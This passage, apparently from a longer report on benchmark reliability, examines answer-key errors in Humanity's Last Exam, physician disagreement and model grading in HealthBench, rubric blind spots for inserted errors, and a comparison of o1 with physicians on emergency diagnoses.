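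Other repairs are debatable. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text that the first accepts or rejects. One question asks what acceptance rate to expect when the same model does both jobs. The contributor answered slightly below 1, because the two jobs use different hardware routines that round numbers differently. Zhai and colleagues changed the reference answer to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer who ran the test might well measure a rate slightly below 1.

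The repairs raised models' scores by about 7 to 10 percentage points on the full set of text-only questions, and by 30 to 40 points on those where the team had changed the question or the answer. The overall gain should equal the gain on the changed questions multiplied by their share of the set, so we can estimate that share from the two gains. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the changed questions, which implies that 26% of the scored questions were changed. Most of the other models' gains give almost the same result. This estimate is better than 73% for comparison with the other audits, though it still includes questions whose wording changed but whose reference answer did not.

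The same arithmetic gives each model's approximate score on the questions that did not change, which appears in the second column below.

| Model | Unchanged questions | Changed questions, old version | Changed questions, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| Grok 4.1 | 24% | 8% | 43% |

After the repairs, the changed questions were easier for every model in the table than the unchanged ones, and far easier for the weakest. Many of the changed questions were probably never hard and passed the exam's filter only because their keys were wrong. The unchanged questions also include uncertain items, some of which may still have wrong keys that lower scores.

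Another possible explanation is that the team took some of the new answer keys from models' answers. The models would then score well on those questions whether or not the new keys were right.

### Whether the audits relied too much on AI

Both FutureHouse and Zhai and colleagues used models to look for errors, so their results could partly reflect the models' own mistakes. FutureHouse also builds the agent it used, and a high error count makes that agent look useful. A literature-search agent is poorly suited to checking this exam, because the organizers asked for questions that resist searching and allowed answers from unpublished research. A correct answer based on one researcher's unpublished data could easily appear to conflict with the literature.

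The concern is more serious for *HLE-Verified*. Its main text says that model output is auxiliary evidence and that experts make the final judgment. But the instructions in its appendix tell one model to act as a "problem-repair expert", another to choose among three candidate repairs as "final adjudicator", and another to audit the result. Even if experts reviewed all of this work carefully, a fluent proposed correction can sway a reviewer, as a model's answers may have swayed one of the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws*.

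Strong disagreement between the models and the key could also prompt a second expert review. The changed questions may therefore include a disproportionate number for which models already consistently gave another answer. The gain of 30 to 40 points shows that the new keys are closer to the models' answers, but it would be much the same even if some of the new keys were wrong.

Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba and tested its Qwen models along with others, but the Qwen model in their results gained about as much as its competitors. Their table lists identical scores for that model and Claude Opus 4.5 on the original exam, 30.0% overall and 14.2% on the changed questions, which may be a copying error.

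An audit that relies more heavily on AI can be badly wrong. For *Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), an independent researcher used a DeepSeek-based tool, two model judges and manual review. The paper gives the exam's error rate as 58%, 47% and 33% in different places. It also claims that at least 26% of GPQA Diamond questions are defective, far above the 3% to 10% that better evidence supports.

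The case against the exam's keys still holds without these audits. The organizers had good reason to want a low number, yet their own experts disagreed with 15% to 18% of the keys. Physicists found a similar rate while preparing the exam's questions for an experiment on how well models check each other's reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions that require several steps of reasoning and found 16 whose keys were incorrect or physically impossible. Given the sample size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 23%. Their work also involved AI, since they used models to help label the solutions in their experiment.

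It also matters less who first noticed an error if other people can confirm it. In one repaired mathematics question, the reference answer was a general formula for the dimension of a certain space in algebraic geometry, and direct calculation for small cases gave different numbers. A mathematician can repeat that calculation without trusting the model, the auditor or the original contributor. The ampule answer can similarly be checked against a published standard. Checking the snakefly answer would require a complete search of the literature or long observation of the insects.

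The combined evidence fairly strongly supports an error rate of about 15% for the exam as a whole. Rates near 30% are plausible for chemistry and biology only if "error" includes questions on which qualified people disagree.

### The 689 unsettled questions

Zhai and colleagues kept the uncertain questions in their release and labeled each with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. They classed a question as uncertain if the experts continued to disagree, or if settling it would require unusual assumptions, an authoritative outside reference or knowledge that the team lacked.

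These reasons call for different remedies. With enough money and time, a benchmark's developers can often recruit experts in a missing specialty, but if the right specialists continue to disagree, the only remedy may be to drop the question.

A large part of the uncertainty seems to come from which experts the team recruited. They had trained in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and the team attempted repairs only in those fields. Of the answers that had failed the first stage, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters remained uncertain in engineering, the humanities and the social sciences. In mathematics and in biology and medicine, the team nearly always reached a verdict and found well over a third of these answers to be wrong.

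Physics is unusual because about two-thirds of the flagged physics items stayed uncertain even though the team had physicists. Yeadon and colleagues, most of whom work in a university physics department, corrected the keys of 14 questions and kept them in their experiment. They discarded 11 others, some because the physics was inconsistent and some because more than one answer was defensible. One discarded question applied Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of cycles it survives, and required a value for the maximum number of cycles. The key used ten million, but one million is equally standard. A physicist can recognize that both values are legitimate but can't tell which one the contributor had in mind.

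## HealthBench: physicians who disagree about the same answer

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, grades answers with rubrics, while GPQA and *Humanity's Last Exam* use answer keys. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages, covering 26 specialties, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Each conversation ends with a message from a patient or a health professional, and the model under test writes the next reply.

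Physicians wrote a rubric for every conversation, with 48,562 criteria in total, or about ten per conversation. TechRound reports that each criterion is worth up to ten points or carries a penalty for misleading advice. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible, according to OpenAI's explanation quoted in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Suppose someone describes chest pain, and the rubric gives ten points for advising emergency care, five for asking how long the pain has lasted, and minus eight for suggesting a night's rest first. A reply that only advises emergency care earns 10 of the 15 available points, or 67%. If it also suggests resting overnight, it earns 2 points, or 13%.

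The model grader, GPT-4.1, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. If a physician needed one minute per criterion, marking a single model's replies would take about 800 hours. To check whether GPT-4.1 grades reliably, OpenAI had physicians mark some of the replies too, usually two physicians for each. Their marks also show how often physicians agree about the same reply.

### How often two physicians agree

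Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these marks, made by 186 physicians. Each mark records whether one reply meets one criterion. The marks cover 29,511 reply-criterion pairs, 94% of which had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

The physicians marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time, so much of their agreement could be due to chance. Two physicians marking at random at that rate would agree on 0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23, or 64.6%, of the cases. With observed agreement of 77.5%, kappa is therefore (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or 0.36. Counting pairs of physicians instead of cases makes better use of the few cases with more than two graders, and gives disagreement of about 22.0% and a kappa of 0.38. A fair overall figure for kappa is 0.37.

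Most of the agreement is about criteria that the replies met. In 100 typical cases with two graders each, about 23% of the marks are "not met", and roughly half of those come from cases where the graders disagreed. A second physician therefore agreed with a "not met" mark, the kind that identifies a bad answer, only 51% of the time, compared with 85% for a "met" mark.

Physicians disagree this much in other work too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of psychiatric diagnosis in which kappa for major depression was 0.28. They also cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' concordance was 75% overall and 48% for atypia, a borderline category between normal tissue and cancer.

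The HealthBench marks cover only 34 "consensus" criteria, which are general enough to apply to many conversations. They can't be used to measure agreement on the thousands of other criteria, each written by physicians for a single conversation. Agreement could be higher where these criteria name a particular fact, because checking whether a reply mentions a certain drug is easier than judging whether it is suitably cautious.

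### Where the disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas checked whether physicians' marks differ because some physicians are stricter than others, which a test-maker could correct for. They split the variance, a measure of how much the marks differ, into three parts. The physician doing the marking accounted for 2.4% of the variance, the criterion being marked for 15.8%, and the particular case for the remaining 81.8%.

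The physicians' pass rates typically fell within about 7 percentage points of the average, while the criteria's pass rates varied by about 17 points. Removing the marks of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Rewriting the criteria would probably not help much either, because the choice of criterion explained 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the statistical model.

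Borgohain and Mariathas overstate the noise in physicians' judgment by treating the whole 81.8% as noise. Some replies meet a criterion that others fail, and two physicians can agree about that. The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. The variance between two marks on the same case is half the disagreement rate, or 0.1125, which is 62% of the total variance of 0.181. Subtracting the 2.4% due to general leniency leaves about 60% as noise. The other 22 percentage points of the 81.8 come from differences between replies that physicians tend to agree on.

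Even after the correction, most of the variance comes from physicians reacting differently to the same case. They may hold stable but different opinions, or they may be inconsistent from day to day. The HealthBench marks cannot be used to separate these causes because no physician marked the same case twice. Inconsistency could explain much of the disagreement, since pathologists in another study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas repeated their earlier verdict on only 53% of biopsies with atypia.

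If test-makers could predict which cases physicians would disagree about, they could reserve extra graders for those cases. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from the length of the reply, the wording of the criterion and numerical representations of the text's meaning. Their best attempt ranked a contested case above an uncontested one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and disagreed about those in between, but this pattern is partly a product of the analysis, which used the same marks to measure both a reply's quality and the disagreement about it.

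### Why the specialty test was weak

Physicians agreed no more often when the question matched their apparent specialty, but the analysis had little chance of detecting such an effect. The data do not include the physicians' specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas had a language model assign a specialty to each conversation, then assumed that each physician's specialty was the most common one among the conversations that physician marked. On average, this specialty made up only 42% of a physician's cases, so many of the guesses were probably wrong. They acknowledge that they could have missed a real effect.

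Family medicine and internal medicine account for 41% of the conversations, and most physicians know something about both, so a narrow surgical question would better test whether a specialist grades differently from other physicians.

A disagreement rate cannot show which physician is right. Suppose a cardiologist notices a dangerous drug combination that a dermatologist misses. This analysis would count their disagreement against specialty match, even though it arose from the cardiologist's expertise. Testing whether specialists grade more accurately would require cases with a trustworthy answer.

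### Missing context and medical uncertainty

Physicians had separately labeled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involve. Borgohain and Mariathas used these labels to compare 8,526 cases.

| Kind of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

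Missing or ambiguous information multiplied the odds that physicians disagreed by about 2.5. Medical uncertainty, where the evidence does not settle the question, had no detectable effect.

Disagreement among physicians was highest, at 30%, for conversations that test whether a model asks for context, and lowest, at 19%, for those that test whether it expresses uncertainty appropriately. When the evidence is unsettled, physicians can agree that a good reply should say so, and they can easily check whether it does. Missing context leaves more room for dispute. If a parent asks how much medicine to give a child without mentioning the child's weight, one physician might accept a table of doses by weight while another insists that the reply ask for the weight first. Both may know the correct dose for every weight.

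Borgohain and Mariathas emphasize that the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. That figure measures how well the labels predict individual cases, and it can make the practical effect look smaller than it is. If the missing information causes the extra disagreement in the third group, supplying it could bring that group's rate down to 13.2% and eliminate about three in ten of all the disagreements in the table.

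Adding the missing details to the questions would also change what the test measures, because real patients leave things out and a useful system has to notice. It may be better to keep the incomplete questions and have the rubric state when a reply must ask for more information and when it may answer conditionally.

### A model grader that agrees with physicians

OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's marks matched physicians' marks about as well as physicians' marks matched each other. OpenAI measured the match with macro F1, which averages how well a grader identifies met criteria and how well it identifies unmet ones. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while physicians compared with other physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

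The choice of measure matters because a program that marked every criterion as met would agree with a physician 77% of the time, almost exactly as often as a second physician does. Its macro F1 would be only about 0.44, because it would never identify an unmet criterion. GPT-4.1 clearly does better than that, and replacing one of two physicians with it would leave the amount of disagreement roughly unchanged.

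GPT-4.1's marks could still be wrong. Nobody knows the right mark for most of the cases where physicians disagree, and when two physicians disagree, any mark the model gives will match exactly one of theirs. In the cases where physicians agree, they and the model may be making the same mistake.

A model grader's errors are also more likely to be in the same direction. HealthBench's physicians differ little in their general strictness, and when many of them share the grading, one physician's harsh mark tends to offset another's lenient one. A single model grader applies the same bias to every reply, so if it overvalues tidy headings, it will do so in all 5,000 conversations.

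*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how far physicians disagreed on a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case. Two separate groups of physicians judged whether models' answers met the criteria, each covering the same 82,500 answer-criterion pairs. Agreement between the two groups, measured by macro F1, averaged 0.77 across the tested models. As a grader, GPT-5.1 scored 0.78 against one group and 0.74 against the other, so by this measure it agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. But GPT-5.1 marked only 36.9% of the criteria as met, whereas the physician groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%.

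A grader's strictness matters less when the aim is only to rank models. Zheng and colleagues also graded the full benchmark with a smaller model trained on physicians' marks, and four of the top five models stayed in the top five. Comparing models with physicians is riskier, because the two write differently and a grader may be stricter with one style than the other.

Agreement also depends on which model wrote the answers. In the same study, macro F1 between the two groups ranged from 0.84 for DeepSeek V3.2's answers to 0.71 for those of Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Physicians often found it hardest to agree on answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. A grader that matched physicians on the answers of 2025 models may therefore need rechecking when the answers change.

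### HealthBench Professional

By late 2026 the original HealthBench no longer separated models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares medical benchmarks, reran it on eight models and excluded it from its index for that reason. The index does include HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026 with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free product for verified U.S. medical professionals.

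OpenAI selected the 525 tasks in HealthBench Professional from 15,079 candidates. The tasks cover consultations, documentation and medical research, and physicians reviewed the material in three rounds. About a third of the tasks come from physicians who deliberately looked for weaknesses in models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI also overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

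Choosing hard tasks keeps the test useful for strong models, but a faulty task can be mistaken for a hard one, as in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Three rounds of review should have removed many faulty tasks, though reviewers who disagree as often as HealthBench's physicians did will not catch them all.

OpenAI also asked physicians to write their own answers, with unlimited time and access to the web. These are the scores that The Decoder reports:

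| Who wrote the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The clinician product beat the physicians by 15.3 points. GPT-5.4 alone beat them by 4.4, so most of the lead came from whatever the product adds to the model. Hard tasks lower everyone's scores, but the search for models' weaknesses probably lowered the models' scores more than the physicians', so the models' lead might be larger on an ordinary sample of clinical questions.

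Newer models have moved further ahead. *InclusionMed* divided the tasks into five kinds of clinical work, and GPT-6 Astra scored above 61 on every one. The ten best models in the project's index had a median score of 69 for patient communication, their strongest area, but only 49 for safety and ethics and 47 for medical calculation.

### How physicians can write criteria for better answers than their own

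Physicians could define a good answer and then fail to write one partly because finding a gap in someone else's answer is easier than writing a complete one. A rubric that several physicians have reviewed can also include points that any one of them would have forgotten, much as the virologists' consensus answers were better than most individual virologists' answers.

Physicians also leave out things that a rubric rewards. In *ClinConsensus*, physicians answered 285 cases, and other physicians graded their answers with the same kind of rubric used for the models. The answers met only 34% of the criteria, or about 10 out of 30. It is hard to believe that physicians know only a third of what their colleagues consider relevant, even though many of the participants were residents still in training. They probably wrote short answers and omitted whatever seemed obvious.

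OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that physicians do not usually write chat-style replies to medical questions, so the format may favor models. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, which should remove some of that advantage. But the test averages only about two criteria per task, so a physician who leaves out one expected point can lose much of the score.

Models' answers may also influence what physicians ask for. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, and their feedback becomes rubrics. A physician who has read hundreds of thorough, neatly organized replies may start to expect those qualities. Reading them could also make the physician better at spotting models' typical mistakes, which would make the rubrics stricter.

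Physicians have become less able to improve on models' replies. In OpenAI's tests of September 2024 models, physicians could raise a reply's score by editing it, though the replies they wrote unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited replies from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians.

A score of 59.0 against 43.7 therefore means that the product's answers contained more of what the reviewing physicians wanted. This is useful evidence, and people can still write criteria for models that surpass them, as long as they can recognize what a better answer would include. But if a model makes an error that none of the physicians foresaw, there may be no criterion to penalize it.

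### Errors that no criterion covers

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often rubrics miss such errors. They took o3's answers to questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. Another model, which did not see the rubrics, then inserted a single error into each answer and left the rest unchanged. The 13 types of error included a wrong dose, an invented study, a missed contraindication and advice to wait when the patient needed urgent care.

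Farrow and colleagues graded both versions of each answer with the benchmark's own rubric. The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie, meaning the error did not change the score. In one example, the score stayed the same even though the error made the dose a hundred times too high.

The summary figure is 1 if the original answer always scores higher than the altered one and 0.5 if the rubric does not distinguish them. For HealthBench it was 0.599, which means that in 100 pairs the original's wins outnumbered its losses by only about 20. For HealthBench Professional it was close to 0.5. That benchmark's rubrics have so few criteria per task that they are unlikely to mention whichever fact was altered.

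The importance of these results depends partly on how serious the inserted errors were. Twelve reviewers examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. Five were doctors, and the others were medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist. In 80.3% of reviews, the reviewer judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

The two reviewers of a pair agreed 69.2% of the time. Reviewers who said "yes" at random 80.3% of the time would agree on 68.4% of pairs, so kappa is only about 0.03. Kappa is low partly because the experiment was designed to produce serious errors, which made the sample lopsided. Still, the reviewers did not reliably judge the same errors to be harmless. Much of the disagreement concerned types such as invented evidence, which may leave the treatment unchanged but give false support for it. The reviewers agreed unanimously that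 wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds mattered, and the rubrics were especially poor at detecting these errors.

The rubrics worked best when a criterion named the fact that the error had changed. Farrow and colleagues showed this in a separate experiment with 490 pairs of correct and false answers and very detailed rubrics. When they removed the criteria that checked specific facts, ties on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. Physicians can often foresee a wrong treatment recommendation and write a criterion for it, but they cannot list every wrong dose or nonexistent study that a model might mention.

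A better model grader does not solve this problem. Farrow and colleagues regraded 2,039 of the HealthBench pairs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, and ties remained the most common result with both. The graders disagreed with each other, especially on general criteria. When a criterion only requires a reply to be medically accurate, the grader has to rely on its own knowledge, which differs between models.

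Farrow and colleagues then tried two remedies. Adding a criterion for each known type of error caught 91% of the invented evidence, but the grader also flagged real studies as invented, particularly ones published after its training data ended. The second remedy was a web search to check every claim in an answer. On 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties, this caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been real mistakes by o3, but clinicians would have to check them to find out.

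### Twelve clinicians who did not know which system they were grading

OpenAI wrote HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, and its own systems score highest in the results it published for both. The company points out that the HealthBench Professional data are public and that its models also rank first in outside evaluations. But a company may, without intending to favor its own products, train its models toward the same idea of a good answer that its benchmark rewards.

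A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* independently compared general-purpose models with specialized clinical products. Its first version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), used HealthBench and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers. According to the published study's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that an OpenAI model was grading an OpenAI benchmark on which another OpenAI model scored highest. The researchers responded by replacing GPT-4.1 with a panel of three models from different companies and adding a blind evaluation by twelve US physicians.

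The physicians graded answers to 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked a private GPT-based assistant during routine work. Because the questions had never been public, models could not have memorized them. Three randomly assigned physicians rated each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which of six systems had written it. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the HealthBench scores from the same study.

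| System | HealthBench, graded by models | Private questions, graded by physicians (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | not reported | 3.27 |

HealthBench and the physicians' ratings both put the three general-purpose models ahead of OpenEvidence and UpToDate, two products built for clinicians. GPT-5.2 led by almost nine points on HealthBench, but the three general-purpose models did not differ significantly in the physicians' ratings. Two of the three model graders came from other companies, so an OpenAI grader alone is unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's lead. It may reflect how OpenAI trains its models, or GPT-5.2 may be better at the kinds of questions in HealthBench, which differ from those the hospital's clinicians asked.

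The physicians agreed little about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa, was only 0.10 to 0.20. Yet each of the twelve physicians rated the general-purpose models above the clinical products. Each physician graded about 150 answers, or 25 from each system, so much of the noise in individual ratings averaged out. A panel can therefore rank systems fairly reliably even when its ratings of a single answer are unreliable.

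The researchers also report higher agreement when they reduce the ratings to acceptable or unacceptable, but their measure inflates the result by assuming that chance agreement is always 50%. The reported values of 0.55 to 0.83 therefore correspond to raw agreement of about 78% to 92%. Average ratings were well above 3, so most answers were probably acceptable, and much of that agreement could be due to chance.

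The comparison may also have favored the general-purpose models in small ways. Clinicians had chosen to ask these questions of a GPT-based assistant. The researchers left the length and layout of each system's answers unchanged, since these affect how useful an answer is, but a physician who used OpenEvidence regularly might have recognized its style. OpenEvidence's lowest rating was for clarity, which suggests that its place in the ranking depends partly on presentation.

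The physicians mostly attributed their low ratings to omissions. They cited incomplete content 55 times and missing safety information 33 times, but factual errors only 20 times and hallucinations or unsupported claims 4 times. The answers may have contained few false statements, but the study cannot show how many the physicians overlooked because the researchers, unlike Farrow and colleagues, did not insert known errors.

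The panel found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content, but with only 100 questions it could easily have missed a difference between harmful-answer rates of 1% and 4%. A larger panel would still judge only the written advice. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, points to a lack of independent evaluations and real-world data on whether either kind of system improves patients' outcomes.

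## An AI compared with physicians on emergency cases

HealthBench's physicians graded advice without knowing what happened to the patients. A hospital record usually shows how a case turned out, so graders can compare an early opinion with the patient's eventual diagnosis. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 76 emergency patients in Boston. It was the last of six experiments comparing physicians with OpenAI's o1 models, which date from late 2024. The models scored higher in most comparisons, though not always by a significant margin. An earlier preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), but the title in *Science* omits "Superhuman".

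### Two earlier trials

Some of the physicians' scores came from two randomized trials by an overlapping team. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The cases came from a 1994 study of diagnostic software and have never been public, so GPT-4 could not have memorized them.

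For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Two graders marked each answer without knowing whether the physician had used GPT-4, and met to discuss any answer where their scores differed by more than 10%. Agreement between the graders, measured by kappa, was 0.66.

The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers had refined their own prompt, while the physicians had no training in prompting, so the physicians may have received worse answers from the same model. They may also have rejected good suggestions because they couldn't tell when GPT-4's answer was better than their own. The trial does not separate these explanations. In another trial, described in a review by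 Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong advice from a model misled even physicians with training in AI, which gives some support to the second explanation.

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists a study of 302 published cases in which physicians found the diagnosis 44% of the time alone and 52% of the time with help from a Google model. The model by itself found it 59% of the time.

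The other trial was about management, meaning decisions about tests and treatment. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) used five cases without clear right answers. Each case needed its own panel of five experts to write the rubric: a member of the research team, two generalists and two subspecialists in the relevant field. The panels revised the rubrics over several rounds, and the team then tested them on two pilot groups. After this preparation, the graders reached a kappa of 0.80 overall but only 0.58 on one case.

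The 92 physicians had a median score of 41% with GPT-4 and 34% without it, and GPT-4 alone scored 42%. These scores look low because the rubrics list every point the experts considered reasonable. Goh and colleagues warn that 40% is neither a pass nor a fail.

Goh and colleagues published one case in full. A 72-year-old woman develops brief episodes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, after gallbladder surgery. Answers are graded out of 23 points, including two for recommending blood thinners, two for considering the patient's preferences, and three for naming a suitable drug. One physician's detailed answer earned 21 points and another's terse answer earned eight. The second physician would have held off on blood thinners, sent the patient home with a heart monitor and arranged a visit to a cardiologist. The physician lost two points for that choice, and most of the other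 missing points were for considerations the physician did not write down.

GPT-4's answer to the same case refers to the patient's stage II chronic kidney disease, which the case never mentions. It also names apixaban, a suitable drug. The rubric has no deduction for the invented illness.

### Who marked each experiment

Brodeur and colleagues reused the cases and rubrics from both trials and added five other tasks, two of them from the same experiment. The table gives the journal's figures.

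| Task | What the graders compared answers with | Agreement | Kappa | Result for the o1 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing 143 difficult published cases | The published diagnosis | 84% | 0.66 | Correct diagnosis listed in 78.3% |
| Choosing the next tests in 136 of those cases | The tests that the patient's doctors used | 87% | 0.26 | Right tests in 87.5% |
| Documenting the reasoning in 20 teaching cases | A ten-point scale for written reasoning | 99% | 0.89 | Full marks on 78 of 80 answers |
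| Managing five cases | The expert panels' rubrics | not reported | 0.71 | Median of 89% |
| Diagnosing six unpublished cases | The 2024 trial's rubric | not reported | 0.42 | Median of 97% |
| Estimating probabilities in five cases | Ranges based on published research | no graders | none | Closer than clinicians on most estimates |
| Diagnosing 76 emergency patients | The final diagnosis from the full record | 54% | 0.51 | Exact or very close diagnosis listed in 67.1% at triage |

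Hundreds of physicians supplied the comparison scores, but four did nearly all the grading of the o1 models. All four were study authors who specialized in internal medicine. One pair graded the published cases, the unpublished cases and the emergency patients, and the other graded the written reasoning and the management cases. A fifth author settled disagreements in three of the experiments.

The kappas vary widely, but they are a poor guide to which tasks were hardest to grade. Nearly all the test plans earned the top mark, and kappa can be low when scores are this lopsided, even if graders usually agree. The kappa for test plans is 0.28 in the preprint instead of 0.26.

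Scores on the written answers were even more skewed, with full marks on 78 of the 80, yet their kappa was 0.89. The graders disagreed on only one answer, and the kappa depends on how they marked the two or three imperfect ones. A single different mark could have changed it a great deal. The 0.42 for the unpublished cases comes from just six answers, most of which scored close to the maximum.

For both the management and unpublished cases, different people graded o1-preview's answers and the physicians' answers from the earlier trials. The only overlap was one grader on the unpublished cases. If the new graders were more generous, that would account for part of the gap between o1-preview's 89% and unaided physicians' 34%. Leniency is unlikely to explain all 55 points, because the rubrics are specific, but the team could have checked by mixing some of the physicians' old answers, unlabeled,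 with the new ones.

The probability estimates needed no graders because each number could be checked against a reference range. In one case, a patient with a low risk of heart disease has a positive stress test. Published research puts the chance of cardiac ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart, at 2% to 11%. The median clinician estimate was 70%, GPT-4's was 69%, and o1-preview's was 11%. In another case, the reference range for the chance of a urinary tract infection after a positive test was 0% to 8.3%, but o1-preview's estimate was 90% and the clinicians' was 80%. These figures, from the preprint, show that a model can be better than physicians on average and still share one of their large errors.

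### The emergency patients

The team randomly selected 80 patients who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center during a two-week period. The hospital had admitted all of them to general medicine or intensive care. The journal version analyzes 76 of these cases and the preprint 79.

Two authors separately read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and wrote down the final diagnosis. They discussed any differences in person. This diagnosis became the reference answer.

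The o1 model, the older GPT-4o and two attending physicians, who are fully qualified senior doctors, then gave their own opinions from three stages of the record:

1. At triage, they saw what a nurse had recorded on arrival, including the patient's age, main complaint and vital signs.
2. After the emergency physician's evaluation, they also saw the history, examination, laboratory results and imaging reports.
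3. On admission, they also saw the notes of the doctors who took over the patient's care.

At each stage they produced a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of possible diagnoses, with no more than five entries.

A physician's list can look very different from a model's, so the team removed the obvious clues to who wrote each one. A program extracted the disease names, a language model spelled out abbreviations, and every list ended up in the same format. An emergency physician compared 100 of the converted lists with the originals and found one error.

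The two authors who had set the final diagnoses then graded the lists from 0 to 5. A 5 means the list contains the exact diagnosis, and a 4 means it contains something very close. The table shows how often each list scored 4 or 5 in the journal version.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
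| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was correct for 51 patients, while the two physicians were correct for 42 and 38. By admission, its lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages but not at the third. The preprint reports slightly lower figures for all three (at triage, 65.8% for o1 and 54.4% and 48.1% for the physicians), in the same order.

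The gap may have narrowed because, from the second stage on, the record included the treating doctors' reasoning, and the admission notes included their assessment and plan. Anyone reading those notes could adopt a diagnosis that another doctor had already proposed. The triage stage is therefore the best test of independent diagnosis, though even there the record included a presumptive diagnosis.

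The graders gave exactly the same score to 54% of the 911 lists. The kappa of 0.51 must give partial credit for close scores, because otherwise it would imply chance agreement of only 7%, far too low when the graders used about five different scores. The headline result depends on how often they disagreed about whether a list reached 4, which a pair of scores such as 4 and 5 would not affect.

The graders also guessed whether each list came from a person or a model. One answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and guessed correctly for 15.2%, and the other answered "can't tell" for 94.4% and guessed correctly for 3.1%. Brodeur and colleagues call the blinding successful. But if both percentages are shares of all the lists, the first grader guessed on 16.4% of them and was right 93% of the time, so that grader could apparently recognize the source of about one list in seven.

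This is unlikely to explain o1's lead. At the same rate, the grader would have recognized about 12 of o1's 76 triage lists. To create a nine-patient lead from those lists alone, the grader would have had to raise most of their scores from below 4 and persuade the other grader to agree, since the two settled disagreements by discussion.

### Whether the scoring rewards long lists

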